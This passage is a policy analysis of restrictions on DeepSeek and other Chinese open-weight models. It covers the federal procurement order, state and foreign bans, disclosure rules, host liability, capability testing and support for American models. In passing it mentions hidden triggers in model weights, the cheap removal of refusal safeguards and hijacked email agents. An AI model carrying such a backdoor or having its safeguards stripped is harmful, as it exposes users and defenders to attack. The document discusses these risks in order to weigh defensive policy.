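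Most of the stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own services. Its servers are in China, its sign-up process collects personal data, and researchers found critical flaws in its iPhone app. Of the reasons Bot Mutiny lists, only the claim that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to weights on an American server. Yet the order also covers products built on those weights. Perplexity's R1 1776 is a retrained DeepSeek model, so the order almost certainly covers it. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models were trained on R1's answers, and an agency lawyer would have to decide whether Nvidia "developed" them "using" DeepSeek.

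Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days if they had a "compelling justification". Counting from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Until they finish removing the products, agencies are supposed to monitor their network traffic for leaks. Monitoring would detect someone using DeepSeek's website but not a copy of R1 running on an agency's own server, because that copy sends nothing out.

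Contractors do much of the checking. They must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they use an excluded product in performing a contract and report any they find within three business days, according to the law firm Crowell's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025). A contractor that lies may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also rewards whistleblowers.

The DeepSeek order applies only to use "in performing a contract", so a contractor may keep using the model for unrelated work. Section 889 applies to a contractor's whole business. If Cotton's proposal did the same, it would be much closer to a general ban, because federal contractors employ roughly a fifth of American workers.

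The order doesn't bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It also doesn't cover other Chinese developers. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations. Excluding companies one at a time will leave gaps like this, and the council would have to review each company separately.

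The Pentagon may close part of the gap. In July it told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for nearly all purposes while a court considers a challenge, according to DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). A separate law bars the Defense Department from contracting with such companies and will bar indirect purchases from June 2027. But the law exempts components, and a contractor could argue that Qwen is just a component of its product.

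Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill deals with such products more directly. Its definition of derivative models is clearer than the phrase "developed using", though officials still couldn't prove distillation without the developer's records.

### Bans by states and other governments

Many governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, mostly on their own devices. Virginia told state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's app from government-issued devices by 12 February 2025. The order covers applications "developed by DeepSeek", so it leaves out an American company's product built on DeepSeek's R1 model (Governor of Virginia, *EO 46*). The governors of Texas and New York also imposed restrictions, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills covering both DeepSeek and other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments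 Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Commerce Department and the US Navy imposed their own bans (Farrell, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, 2026).

Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products, apps and web services in February 2025. Taiwan barred government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek, though most other governments left out the infrastructure operators. Several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers.

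The Czech Republic has the most carefully limited restriction. Its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, and the government banned them from state administration. But the warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if their code was available for analysis and they ran locally, without contacting the company's servers. This addresses the best-documented risk, data going to China, without restricting researchers. It doesn't protect against a trigger hidden in the weights, so it would be too weak for a military system.

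### Comparing the alternatives

| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | Can officials check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | Data leaks, dependence, possible sabotage | At hosts and large companies, but not among individuals |
| Procurement exclusion | Leaks and flaws in government systems | Mostly, through contractors' inquiries and reports |
| Ban in critical infrastructure | A rare flaw with severe effects | Yes, where regulators already audit operators |
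| Disclosure of a model's origin | Hidden use and unnoticed dependence | Partly, from company records |
| Liability for hosts | Careless hosting and deployment | Courts check after someone suffers harm |
| Safety tests for every capable model | Cyberattacks and hijacked agents | Yes, since anyone can test open weights |
| Support for American open models | Dependence and high prices | Only roughly, from usage figures |

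The House chairmen recommend several of these together, with a "narrow waiver process" for federal use. Their proposed ban in critical infrastructure is the easiest to justify. It would also be practical, because mandatory standards already require American grid operators to assess their software suppliers, and auditors check that they do.

### Disclosure

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the website disclosure rule that officials discussed in November, but said risks remain even when a company runs a model on its own infrastructure.

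A website notice would embarrass companies more than it would protect anyone. Knowing that Qwen summarises support calls doesn't help Airbnb's guests much. The chairmen's proposed AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product, would be more useful because it would go to buyers who can act on it. With such a list, a defence contractor choosing a coding tool could have seen that Composer 2 came from Kimi.

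American courts have treated such labels differently depending on how accusatory they are. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. The same year, it struck down part of a rule that required companies to state on their websites that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that fund war in Congo. The judges objected to making companies confess blame. A plain statement that a product uses Alibaba's Qwen looks more like the meat label, but the rule would be harder to defend if officials said its aim was to shame companies.

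Canada and Mexico won a WTO case against the meat labels, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork in 2015 after the WTO authorised about $1 billion a year in retaliation. A rule that required every company to name its base model, whatever its nationality, would be safer from such a challenge and give buyers more information.

### Liability for hosts

The administration's unissued 2025 plan would have made American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models. An ordinary negligence rule would be more reasonable, under which a host would pay for harm if it failed to take sensible precautions, such as testing a model and filtering what its agents read.

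Published tests would strengthen this rule. After CAISI's results, a company that sold email agents running R1-0528 without extra protection could hardly claim it didn't know the risk. The rule would apply equally to a careless company running Llama, and it would give hosts a reason to choose safer models without forbidding any.

But liability works only when victims can trace the harm. If a hidden flaw in a model's code let hackers into a bank two years later, the bank might never connect the break-in to the model. Liability also does nothing about people who run models at home and cannot pay damages.

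### Testing every capable model

Tests for cyber misuse should be based on what a model can do, because attackers don't care where it was made. The government's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models after release. For this risk, coverage after release matters more for open models, because a closed model's developer can still fix or withdraw it.

Testers would have to measure what an open model can do after someone removes its safeguards. A 95% refusal rate is little assurance if spending $4,400 can lower it to 5%. The results couldn't lead to a recall, but officials could use them to warn companies, restrict commercial hosting of the most dangerous models and help defenders prepare.

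Tests are more useful if they come before release. Commey considers a policy in which selected defenders get a model early and everyone else gets it later. The early copy gives defenders a real lead only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the early period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

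μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and λ is Commey's 0.95, a three-month head start works 57% of the time and a six-month one 74%. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching it. At the same rates, that would have given defenders an 11% chance, and attackers could use K3's API in the meantime. Commey's model also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, so the true odds would be lower.

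American officials can require such a delay only from developers within their reach. If they imposed it on Meta and Nvidia while Chinese labs kept publishing within days, they would slow the American alternatives to Chinese models. An agreement with Beijing would avoid this. China's proposed export limits on very large models suggest it may also want to control the release of the largest weights, though for its own reasons.

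### Building American alternatives

Cotton, the House chairmen and the companies that build on open models all want better American ones. The chairmen asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use those developers' models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

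This is the only measure on the list that would reduce both dependence and prices. Companies can already use Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, but customers still prefer Chinese models for many jobs. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. American models would have to match them on quality and price, which could take several releases.

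Federal help would also weaken Washington's complaint about Chinese subsidies, because free computing for an American lab that gives its model away looks much like a Chinese province's computing vouchers. Attackers could strip the safeguards from a better American open model as easily as from Zhipu's, so federal money spent to reduce dependence on Chinese models would add to the supply of models that criminals can use.
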